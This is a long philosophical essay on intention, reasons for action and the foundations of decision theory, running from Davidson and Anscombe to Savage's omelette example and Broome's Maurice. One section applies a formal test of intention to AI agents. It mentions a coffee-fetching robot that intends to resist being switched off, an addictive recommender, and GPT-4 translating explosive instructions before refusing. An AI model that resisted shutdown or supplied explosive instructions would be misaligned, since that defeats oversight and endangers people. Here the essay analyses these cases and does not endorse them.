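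Philosophers who reject the causal view can reply that Davidson created this problem by starting with a state of mind and a separate movement. On the reading of Anscombe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intention is not something we add to behaviour already described in other terms. The order from moving his arm to pumping, filling the cistern and poisoning people is part of what the man is doing. The climber did not loosen his hold as a step towards anything, so his movement belongs to no such order, and we can tell that it was not intentional without listing the acceptable causal routes.

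That is a fair description of the climber, but "as a step towards" is the connection Davidson wanted to explain. For the employee who hates the chiefs, one series of descriptions ends with his wages and another with their deaths, and something has to make the first series the one that gives his reason. The obvious candidate is that he would keep pumping if the water were clean, which a causalist can explain by what is moving him. The climber shows that Davidson's account is incomplete, but not that acting for a reason can be explained without causes. Anscombe may not have disagreed, since Speaks points out that she denied only that every reason is a "mental cause", meaning something in consciousness that prompts an act.

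One could also hold that beliefs help to cause actions but don't determine the agent's reasons. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, gives the example of Ashwin, who buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. On Davidson's kind of view, Sarah's liking lilies is one of Ashwin's reasons if he acts on the belief that she likes them. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view, it is one of his reasons if earlier gifts of lilies worked because people liked them and those successes explain why he buys lilies now. Butterfill thinks each view is right about a different kind of action, since infants, dogs and rats act purposefully without being able to reflect on their reasons.

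### A definition for artificial agents

An artificial agent may have no answer to "Why?", or none that we can trust. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a test that doesn't rely on the agent's answer. As a first approximation, an agent intended a result if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same result. Staying in bed would serve the conspirator just as well as pumping if the household were certain to drink the poison anyway, but not if only the clicking of the pump were certain. The test therefore counts the poisoning as intended, but not the clicking.

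To make this exact, they use causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision as a network. A square stands for the agent's decision, circles for other events, and diamonds for utilities. Arrows run from each item to whatever it directly affects, and an arrow into the square marks something the agent can observe before deciding. The full model adds a rule for working out each circle and diamond, and probabilities for background factors outside the agent's control. A "setting" is one complete state of those factors. The setting and the agent's policy together determine everything else in the model.

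Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed any policy in some set of alternatives. By the definition of Ward and colleagues, it intentionally causes the outcomes of a group of variables O in setting e if we can find a group of variables Y, a set of settings for each variable in Y, and an alternative policy π′ that meet three conditions:

- Y includes everything in O, and e is among the settings for each variable in O.
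- The expected utility of π is no greater than that of π′ with Y guaranteed. "Guaranteed" means that each variable in Y, in its chosen settings, takes the value it would have had under π.
- The second condition fails if we remove any variables from Y, or any of their settings.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. They give no figures, so suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he doesn't care about the car. Lighting the fire has utility 100 − 40 = 60, and not lighting it has utility 0. If the car will be destroyed anyway, not lighting the fire still has utility 0. If Bob will get the money anyway, not lighting it has utility 100, which is more than 60, so he intended to get the money. Guaranteeing both results also gives 100, but guaranteeing the money alone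 is enough to stop him, so destroying the car was a side effect. It would still be a side effect if Bob felt sorry for Alice and the loss of her car lowered his utility by 10. Lighting the fire would then have utility 50, and a guaranteed payment would still stop him.

The settings matter when chance is involved. For example, an algorithm might get utility 1 if a user watches what it recommends and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, and will watch anything that matches this preference or is addictive. Always showing addictive content has expected utility 1. Always showing comedy has expected utility 0.5, which rises to 1 if we guarantee that the user also watches when they want drama. An algorithm that always shows addictive content therefore intentionally causes the user to watch when they want drama. Comparing it with always showing drama gives the same result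 for when they want comedy. But if the user falls asleep with the app running, the app counts them as watching whatever the algorithm showed. Guaranteeing that they are counted as watching while asleep changes nothing, so the algorithm did not intend it.

Which results count as intended depends on which alternatives we allow. Showing each user what they prefer also has expected utility 1, even when no outcome is guaranteed. If that were the only alternative, the addictive policy would have no intended results.

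The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because if any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it. These steps correspond to the middle of Anscombe's series, where the man fills the cistern to poison the household.

### Testing GPT-4

To apply this definition, we need to know the agent's utilities and how it models the world, which we can't simply look up for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore added a behavioural version, in which we guarantee a result and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and guaranteeing less would not have had this effect, the agent intended the result.

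Ward and colleagues applied this test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained an agent on such levels and then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues concluded that it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did not run to the end when the coin was in front of it, so they concluded that it did intend to get the coin. By the same test, a torpedo does not intend to sink a ship if it would keep steering towards the noise even when another torpedo was certain to sink the ship first.

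They also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. They took this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help. In another test they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user said "banana", and kept hinting if the user said "apple".

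In a third test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this odd result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. Or it may have known all along, and the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm.

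The test is supposed to guarantee one result and change nothing else, but a sentence in a prompt also gives the model information. The same doubt applies to the ambulance example, though less strongly, because the new answer makes sense if help is coming. These were demonstrations on a few prompts, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Since then, some researchers have compared a model's actions with its internal representations, and others have trained models so that different purposes would lead to different actions.

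### What the definition takes for granted

The behavioural version still needs a utility function. Ward and colleagues proved that it agrees with the original definition if the agent maximises expected utility under every intervention, and chooses its policy over the alternative only when that policy is strictly better. Because this result assumes a utility function, an observer can't use it to find out whether a system has one. The observer and the agent must also share a model of what causes what. Without these assumptions, an observer using the test may attribute intentions to almost anything whose behaviour varies with its circumstances.

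The definition also applies only if the agent made a decision. If we draw the climber's loosening of his hold as a decision square, the definition implies that he intended to be rid of the weight, since holding on would have been just as good if the weight were certain to disappear. But in Davidson's example, he never chose to loosen his hold. We have to determine whether the movement belongs in a square before we can apply the definition, so the definition can't solve the problem of deviant causal chains.

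Even when an agent clearly made a decision, what it intended depends on its utilities. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and destroying her car is worth 20 to him. If his garage is worth 40, burning it for a payment of 100 has utility 100 + 20 − 40 = 80. He would leave the garage alone if the payment were guaranteed, so the loss of the car is a side effect. If the garage is worth only 10, the fire has utility 110, which is more than the guaranteed payment. He would then leave the garage alone only if both the payment and the loss of the car were guaranteed, for a total of 120. In this case Bob intended to destroy the car, although he lit the same fire and dislikes Alice just as much.

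In that last case, either the money or the spite would have been enough reason to light the fire. Davidson would allow that Bob might have acted for only one of them, but the definition rules this out because, under it, whatever raises Bob's utility also motivates him. We could check by giving Bob the money in advance and seeing whether he still lit the fire. If his utilities only summarise choices like that one, then "he intended to destroy the car" also only summarises them, and we still don't know what motivated him.

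## A cook and a sixth egg: utilities derived from choices

We made up the utilities for Bob's garage and then worked out what he would do. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started instead with a person's preferences and showed how to calculate from them both how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is.

His best-known example is about making an omelette. Somebody has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The outcomes below are Savage's, and the utilities in brackets are invented.

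| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (6) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (6) | Five-egg omelette (7) |

If the cook thinks there is a 20% chance that the egg is rotten, the expected utilities are:

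- bowl: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- saucer: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4
- throwing it away: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.2

She should use the saucer. With these utilities, the bowl is best if the chance of a rotten egg is below one in seven, and throwing the egg away is best if the chance is above three in four.

### From preferences to numbers

Now suppose we know the cook's preferences but none of the numbers. To find her probability that the egg is rotten, we can let her choose between two bets. One wins her a bottle of wine if the egg is rotten, and the other wins her the same bottle if she draws a red ball from a bag of a hundred. If she is indifferent when 20 of the balls are red, her probability is 0.2. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring beliefs with bets. Savage's proof needs no bag, because he assumes there are infinitely many states of the world, which the cook can divide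 as finely as necessary into events she would be equally happy to bet on.

The utilities then come from gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Savage defined an act as a function from states to outcomes, so each row of the table is an act. He proved that if the cook's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function p and a utility function u for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. He also proved that p and u are unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit for u.

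The axioms require preferences among many acts. Any way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an act, so the table's six outcomes and two states give 36 acts, of which the cook can perform only three. One of the others produces a six-egg omelette, with nothing to wash, even if the sixth egg is rotten.

### What the numbers describe

Buchak separates two disagreements about whether these numbers describe anything in the cook. The first is over whether we discover utilities from preferences, as we read a temperature off a thermometer, or define them by preferences, a view she calls constructivism. The second is over whether utility is psychologically real, perhaps as strength of desire, or just a convenient way of writing preferences down, a view she calls formalism. Anyone who thinks we discover utilities must also think they are real, but constructivists can take either side of the second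 disagreement. Functionalists, for example, hold that utility is a real mental state that consists at least partly in its role in someone's preferences.

Wedgwood points out in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that the choice between realism and formalism affects which axioms matter. For a formalist, having a utility function just means satisfying all the axioms, including those that require a complete ranking. A realist can say that the cook wants a six-egg omelette to a definite degree even if she has no preferences about impossible omelettes, although we couldn't then use the theorem to prove it.

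The theorem doesn't settle the matter by itself. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller without it being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

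Such a mind may well be impossible, but as Meacham and Weisberg argue, that is a further claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, and it does not follow from the theorem.

### "Because it had the highest expected utility"

Suppose the cook uses the saucer and someone says she did so because it had the highest expected utility. If utility measures how strongly she wants things, this is a real explanation and might be false. She may have thought a rotten egg unlikely but dreaded losing the other five, or she may have used the saucer out of habit, in which case the explanation is wrong.

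If we define her utilities by her choices, the explanation is circular. The saucer has the highest expected utility because she is disposed to choose it, so we are explaining her choice by her disposition to make it. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reports his argument that utilities defined this way cannot explain what causes an agent's choices.

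The statement has some content because it implies that this choice fits the cook's other choices, and we can use that to make predictions. The philosopher Francesco Guala regards preferences as dispositions to choose, given certain beliefs. According to Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, Guala thinks that knowing which circumstances trigger which choice is informative even if we don't know the mechanism. The mechanism is mainly psychological in a person, but not in a jellyfish or a robot. But we can know that the cook is disposed to use saucers without knowing what the cook was trying to achieve.

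Using the utilities to justify the cook's choice is circular too, because we can adjust them to fit whatever she does. If she had used the bowl, we could have concluded that she hates washing up more than we thought, and lowered both saucer outcomes by 2, to 7 and 4. The saucer's expected utility would then be 6.4, less than the bowl's 8.

The two readings of "maximise expected utility" differ here. If the cook's utilities really are those in the table, using the bowl violates the narrow norm, "maximise your utility function". But no such choice on its own can violate the wide norm, "be such that there is some utility function you maximise", because some function will always fit it.

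Only a set of choices, taken together, can violate the wide norm. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people will drive across town to buy groceries for $40 rather than $50, but not to buy a computer for $2,285 rather than $2,295. If the drive is equally tiresome and $10 is worth the same both times, no utility function fits both choices. But the norm does not determine whether these people should make both trips or neither. They could also say that they enjoy a proportionally bigger bargain more. Meacham and Weisberg think that if utility includes every impulse and habit in this way, it is only what remains of preference after we factor out belief.

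They also describe Jones, who pours a glass of old single malt down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. He satisfies the wide norm as long as his preferences match those of some possible puritan. His action can violate the narrow norm, but only if he has a utility function that his preferences fail to reflect.

Buchak shows that even some constructivists can allow for such failures. If someone usually gets up at seven to run but occasionally sleeps through her alarm, we would say that she prefers to exercise in the morning. Her utilities could depend on her preferences as a whole, in which case a single choice might go against them. The reasoning is still circular, but it now takes in more choices, since we judge each one by the others. It doesn't establish that the usual pattern, rather than the exception, reflects what she is trying to achieve.

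### Rival sets of beliefs

Even if we assume that the cook has real beliefs and desires, more than one set of them fits her preferences. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Lyle Zynda (2000) replaces every probability p with b = 9p + 1. The cook's degree of belief is then 8.2 that the egg is good and 2.8 that it is rotten. Certainty gets 10 and impossibility gets 1, so these numbers aren't probabilities on any scale that starts at zero. They also don't add up as probabilities would. The egg is certain to be either good or rotten, but 8.2 and 2.8 add up to 11, not 10.

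If the cook multiplied these numbers by her utilities and added the results, she would sometimes choose differently. When the chance of a rotten egg is 10%, the bowl has expected utility 9 and the saucer 8.7. The new degrees of belief are 9.1 and 1.9, which would give the bowl 91 and the saucer 93.3. So we have to change the rule too. For each state, we multiply b by the utility of the outcome and subtract that utility, then add the results. When the chance of a rotten egg is 20%, the saucer gets (8.2 × 9 − 9) + (2.8 × 6 − 6) = 75.6, the bowl gets 72, and throwing the egg away gets 55.8.

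These scores are nine times the expected utilities, because (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu. The same holds for every act, so the cook's preferences can't show whether she maximises expected utility using p or this other quantity using b.

Meacham and Weisberg use a stranger function, 1/(1 − p) − 2, against the philosopher David Christensen. He argued that a rational person would rather stake a prize on whatever she is more confident of, and that only one set of degrees of belief fits such preferences. With their function, the cook's confidence is 3 that the egg is good and −0.75 that it is rotten, so she should still bet that it is good. Any number of functions that aren't probabilities therefore fit her bets as well as the one probability function that does.

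Defenders of probabilities reply that these are the same beliefs in a different notation. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, develops this reply by comparing beliefs to lengths. We could add a fixed amount to every length in metres as long as we rewrote the laws that mention length, such as the one relating a spring's stretch to the force on it. The springs would behave as before. In the same way, b with its changed rule is expected utility theory written differently.

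Meacham and Weisberg answer that treating all functions with the same order as equivalent loses too much. We hardly need to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but we might hesitate between Bush and Dick Cheney being aliens. The obvious explanation is that the gap in confidence is much larger in the first case, and a ranking doesn't include the sizes of gaps. This is a good objection to Zynda, who accepts that only the ranking is real. But it doesn't show that b is a rival to p, because the gaps in b have the same relative sizes as those in p, so the defenders seem to be right about this example.

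*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* also describes a kind of rival that is harder to dismiss. Suppose the cook thinks the egg is as likely to be rotten as good, and every outcome is worth 1.6 times the figure in the table if the egg is good and 0.4 times if it is rotten. The saucer's expected utility is then 0.5 × 14.4 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 8.4, as before. The bowl still gets 8 and throwing the egg away still gets 6.2. None of the 36 acts changes its score. The bet on the wine can't be used to tell the two accounts apart either, because the wine is also worth less to her if the egg is rotten, so she still treats the bet as a 20% chance of getting the wine.

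The two descriptions differ in what the cook believes and how much she cares. In the first, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the egg is rotten, and she uses the saucer as a precaution against something fairly unlikely. In the second, she thinks the chance is 50% but cares less about what happens if the egg is rotten. Savage's theorem gives only the first description because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. That assumption may be true of our cook, but her preferences would be the same if it were false.

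### Minds in economics

We could ask the two cooks how likely they think it is that the egg is rotten, but the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would not accept the answers as evidence of a difference between them. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's paper "The case for mindless economics" (2008): economists should test theories only against choices, theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and a theory should set out those implications by describing agents as maximising something. Moscati quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as calling the terms "utility maximization" and "choice" synonymous. On this view, economists have no difference between our two cooks to study.

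That is sensible for some purposes. Someone forecasting egg sales doesn't need to know why people use saucers. Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer by arguing that economics is mainly about markets, where individual quirks can be ignored. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, recommends the behavioural interpretation even to people who want psychological explanations.

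Dietrich and List reply that no science has to decide permanently what counts as evidence. Physicists have found ways to detect particles that they once knew only from theory, and economists may find that what people say, or what happens in their brains, helps to test a theory of choice. Even if choices were the only evidence, the theory could still be about something other than choices. Archaeologists, for example, study broken pots to find out how people lived. Similarly, we believe in electrons, which we can't see directly, because our best theories depend on them.

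Dietrich and List think we should accept beliefs and preferences for the same reason. They don't think this reduces economics to neuroscience, because we can explain the cook's choices by what she wants without mentioning her neurons.

Other critics, whom Moscati reviews, point out that economists' own models include preferences that no choice could reveal. In game theory, players have preferences among results that depend partly on what others do, so no player can choose between them alone. Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation also relies on preferences between situations that the decision maker can't choose. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who says that preferring something just means choosing it.

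Moscati isn't convinced by Dietrich and List's positive argument, though. It assumes that we know which theory of choice is best, and some respectable theories explain decisions by simple rules of thumb, without any preferences. Our cook may use a saucer because her grandmother taught her always to do so. We could test for that by giving her eggs so fresh that each has only a 1% chance of being rotten. A cook with the utilities in the table would then use the bowl, while one following her grandmother's rule would still use the saucer. But if the rule were to use a saucer only for eggs more than a week old, the two cooks might be much harder to tell apart.

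Okasha (2015) argues in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that the mentalist interpretation is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behavioural one to say how they ought to choose. The second claim may seem surprising, since utilities defined by choices can't justify those choices.

But the mentalist has a problem too. Even if we know exactly how strongly the cook wants each outcome, we still need a reason why she should maximise the average of those strengths rather than give extra weight to the worst that could happen. The axioms don't provide one. They guarantee that her preferences maximise the average of some function, but, as Buchak notes, that function may not measure how strongly she wants each outcome. The behavioural interpretation avoids this problem because it defines her utility function as whichever one fits her preferences. But the norm of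 maximising expected utility then requires only that her preferences be consistent, whatever she is trying to achieve.

### Reading a mind from its preferences

In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider how much an ideal observer could learn from someone's preferences. They imagine an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla, including how she is disposed to behave, but not what she believes, wants or means by her words. Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis thought decision theory could help such an interpreter work these things out. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing representation theorem fails at this in at least one of three ways.

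**Underdetermination.** Davidson and Lewis relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory, which treats preferences as preferences for one piece of news over another and makes fairly modest demands on them. But these preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson compare the news that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career with the same news about Copenhagen. Suppose that, for Karla, the London news has probability 0.2 and utility 4, and the Copenhagen news has probability 0.3 and utility 1, on a scale where learning nothing new has utility 0.

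We can now multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + u/4, where u is its utility, and divide its utility by the same number. The London news gets probability 0.4 and utility 2, and the Copenhagen news gets 0.375 and 0.8. The products are still 0.8 and 0.3. If all her original utilities are safely above −4, the new probabilities still obey the laws of probability and all her preferences stay the same. But she now thinks the London news is more likely than the Copenhagen news, the reverse of her original view.

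Savage's theorem gives a single probability function only for someone who has preferences among all the acts in the theorem. Some of these acts have the same outcome in every state, even if a meteorite kills everyone soon in one state and humanity survives for another 200,000 years in another. A newer version of the theorem needs only two such acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are impossible. If people needed preferences like these to have beliefs and desires, nobody would have beliefs or desires.

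Joyce and Richard Bradley each get a single probability function from Jeffrey's theory by adding facts about Karla that her choices don't reveal. Joyce had to add facts about which of two things she is more confident of, because the interpreter can't read her confidence off her behaviour. Bradley adds her preferences about conditionals, such as whether she would rather learn that if there is chicken there will be white wine, or that if there is beef there will be beer. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals reveals which conditional she would rather learn.

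Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim to have ruled out every future theorem, and their argument doesn't count against using choices as one kind of evidence among others. We can also ask the cook how likely she thinks the egg is to be rotten. But her answer helps only if we already understand her language and have reason to believe her.

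## A guest who leaves the last apple: how the description of outcomes decides what counts as rational

One of the outcomes in the cook's table was "six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash". If we leave out the washing-up, inspecting the egg in a saucer gives her the same omelette as breaking it straight into the bowl when the egg is good, and a five-egg omelette instead of none when it is rotten. A cook who broke a very fresh egg straight into the bowl would then seem to be risking five eggs for nothing. She looks sensible only because the table mentions the washing-up, and whoever wrote the table had to know that she minds it.

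The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we always need knowledge of this sort to judge whether choices are consistent, because the check has to refer to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea that consistency can be checked from the choices alone, which many theorists had accepted, "essentially confused".

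### The last apple

A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but taking the last one is bad manners, so she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set out Sen's example in symbols. Let x be taking nothing, y taking one apple and z taking the other. The guest chooses x from the menu {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. These choices break Sen's own condition α, under which someone who chooses an option from a menu should also choose it from any shorter menu that contains it. They also break the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks x over y on one occasion should not pick y on another when x is available. No utility function fits both choices, since the first requires u(x) to be greater than u(y) and the second requires the reverse.

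The solution is to treat y as two outcomes. If "taking an apple and leaving one" has utility 2, "taking nothing" 1 and "taking the last apple" 0, the guest gets the best available outcome both times.

Sen has another example with the same pattern. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than stay at home, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor learns something about the host from the longer menu, and tea in a house where people take cocaine is less attractive, whereas the apple guest learns nothing new about apples. So an observer can't tell from the pattern of x, y and z whether the explanation lies in the chooser's beliefs or in what she cares about.

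Bossert and Suzumura instead treat the apple as the same outcome whether or not it is the last, and add a list of forbidden choices. Here the list contains only the choice of y, the apple, from the menu {x, y}. The guest is rational if she picks the best of what the list permits. On this account she always prefers the apple to nothing, but manners stop her taking the last one. If we redescribe the outcomes, she prefers nothing to the last apple. If she would take the last apple when hungry enough, she is probably weighing manners against food, which fits the redescribed outcomes better than a flat prohibition. Bossert and Suzumura also place almost no restriction on the list, so we could forbid everything except what a person actually takes, and any behaviour would then count as rational. They don't recommend doing that, but to avoid it we have to know which norms the person really follows.

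### Maurice's holidays

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses in detail the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, a man choosing how to spend a holiday.

| Options | Maurice chooses | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Cities bore him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

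He doesn't think choosing Rome over mountaineering is cowardly, because a trip to Rome is cultured. His preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, and no three numbers could represent them. Yet he has a sensible explanation for each one.

We can again split an outcome in two. Staying at home without cowardice gets a utility of 3, Rome 2, mountaineering 1, and staying at home out of cowardice 0. All three choices now maximise utility.

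A money pump doesn't show which description of the outcomes is right. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader £5 to swap it for a ticket to Rome, and another £5 to give up Rome and stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountaineering ticket again for £5. Maurice can no longer stay at home without turning down mountaineering, so he pays. He has lost £15 and is back where he started, and he might have been wiser not to deal with this trader. But his preferences are circular only if staying at home is the same outcome whether or not he has turned down mountaineering. If those are two outcomes, the trader's last offer replaced the one he had paid for with a worse one, and he paid again to avoid it. Filipović likewise thinks money pumps can help here only if we already assume that the right outcomes are goods people can exchange.

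### Broome's dilemma

Broome used Maurice to attack a version of Hume's view of ends that many decision theorists share. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Both hold that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Only moderate Humeans also hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and the standard example is circular preferences.

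A moderate Humean who recognises only three outcomes has to call Maurice irrational, although he seems perfectly reasonable. If she adds a fourth to make his preferences rational, she needs a reason not to do the same for everyone else.

Filipović uses Herb as an example of someone whose preferences should not be made rational by redescribing the outcomes. Herb is buying shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates investing in Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If we put "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom, his preferences are no longer circular.

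This works for any circle. If we write the rejected alternative into every outcome, Maurice's three choices involve six outcomes: home rather than Rome, Rome rather than home, and so on. No outcome appears in more than one choice. Transitivity constrains preferences only when they have an outcome in common, so nobody could ever violate it by choosing between pairs. The moderate Humean would then have no circular choices left to criticise, and would in practice agree with the extreme one. (Writing an agent's whole history into each outcome takes this further still.)

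### A choice that nobody can face

James Dreier (1996) tried to defend the moderate Humean. He accepted that choices alone can't show that someone's preferences are intransitive, because we can always describe the outcomes more finely. But he pointed out that the finer description commits the person to further preferences, which they might not have.

According to the four-outcome ranking, Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity he must also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never act on that preference, because staying home when he could go mountaineering is cowardly. Dreier called such preferences "non-practical". Even a full account of what Maurice would do in other situations would leave this preference out, because a choice between those two outcomes can't arise.

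Dreier thought that Maurice could still find out whether he has the preference by imagining the two holidays with the cowardice removed. His preferences are transitive if he would then rather stay at home, and intransitive if he would still rather go mountaineering. We might also ask whether he chooses mountaineering over home because it matters to him that staying home would mean turning down mountaineering. If he had never noticed that his choices went in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care, Dreier would count him as irrational.

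In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she chooses home over Rome. She would rather ski than stay at home whatever else was available, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable as his.

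Dreier has a good answer to this. In Mauricette's case, we split the outcome Rome and ask whether she would choose Rome over home if it didn't make her homesick. She would. Mamou foresees this kind of answer and objects that people would have to check a great many imaginary comparisons. A more serious difficulty is that we can't pick the right comparison for Mauricette until we know that homesickness is what bothers her.

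Filipović raises a different problem, which is that Herb may pass the test too. Herb might prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen if he could somehow choose between them. His preferences would then pass, though Filipović thinks they look as circular as ever.

### Differences it is rational to care about

Broome's own solution was to limit which differences count. We may treat two outcomes as distinct only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference. Broome regarded these as essentially the same condition.

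For Broome, a difference between two outcomes justifies a preference if it makes one better than the other. What Fiat's shares are listed next to doesn't make them a better or worse investment, so Herb is still irrational. If turning down mountaineering really is cowardly, Maurice's two ways of staying at home differ in how good they are, and he isn't irrational. Filipović applies the rule this way, but Mamou takes it to imply that the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. The rule can't settle this by itself, because somebody has to decide whether Maurice would be a coward and whether that would matter.

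Less serious feelings are harder to classify. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is enough to make this a different outcome, Herb's hatred of Fiat might be enough as well. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should give up an option he values more to count as rational.

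The rule also means the theory is no longer neutral about ends, because we must first decide which differences are worth caring about, and that is partly a judgment about which purposes are worth having.

### What matters to the chooser

Mamou thinks Broome is asking decision theory to do something outside its scope, because the theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. Savage, for example, wanted descriptions of the world that left out no relevant aspect. On this view, Maurice's cowardice belonged in the description from the start because he cares about it, so it is not an excuse he adds after somebody points out that his preferences are cyclic.

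Filipović replies that this excuses Herb again, since he clearly treats the other shares he is considering as relevant. But something can affect a person's choice without being part of what they want. Herb wants only the highest return, and Fiat's return does not depend on which other shares he was considering. He is therefore choosing badly by his own standards, and we can say so without telling him what he ought to want. If he also wants to avoid owning Fiat shares after passing up Volkswagen, he is odd but consistent.

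The two versions of Herb make the same choices between pairs of shares. To tell them apart, we could show him that Fiat will earn the same in either case. This gives him a reason to change one of his choices if he wants only returns, but not if he minds the comparison. We need to know which Herb we have before we can write down a utility function, because none fits the choices of a Herb who wants only returns, while a Herb who minds the comparison needs one with four numbers.

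The guest who leaves the last apple presents the same problem. Suppose she left the single apple on a Friday and took one of two apples on a Saturday. Her choices are consistent if we describe what she refused as "the last apple", but they are equally consistent if we describe it as "an apple on a Friday". We could test these descriptions by offering her a full basket next Friday. But we would run that test only if we had thought of both, and we thought of "the last apple" because we know about manners.

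Filipović suggests an alternative, which is not to split outcomes at all and to accept that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. On this view, Maurice may be rational without any redescription of the outcomes, but he has no utility function over home, Rome and mountaineering, so a theory of maximising utility cannot explain his choices among them.

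### Coffee one day, tea the next

Thoma argues that even when we have found a description that makes somebody's choices consistent, the resulting preferences don't give the person's reasons. In her example, her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available on both days. He explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would make her less nervous.

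If he puts this into a model with the outcomes "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", the model fits her choices only if she is indifferent between the two or her preferences changed overnight. She isn't indifferent, because on either day she would have chosen the same drink even if she had to go and look for it. So the outcomes must include the caffeine and the meeting. To cover other mornings, they must also include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is late, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is in the room.

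The flatmate's explanation cited coarse desires, such as wanting to taste coffee or stay calm, but the model contains only a preference for one long list of circumstances over another. From that preference alone, we can't tell whether she chose the tea because of any particular item on the list or in spite of it.

Thoma gives the example of a child who swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another. If we ask the child why she picked that card and she answers "because I preferred it", we will think she is making fun of us. We wanted to know whether the card was prettier, completed a set, or would help her in a later game. A list of every feature of both cards wouldn't tell us either.

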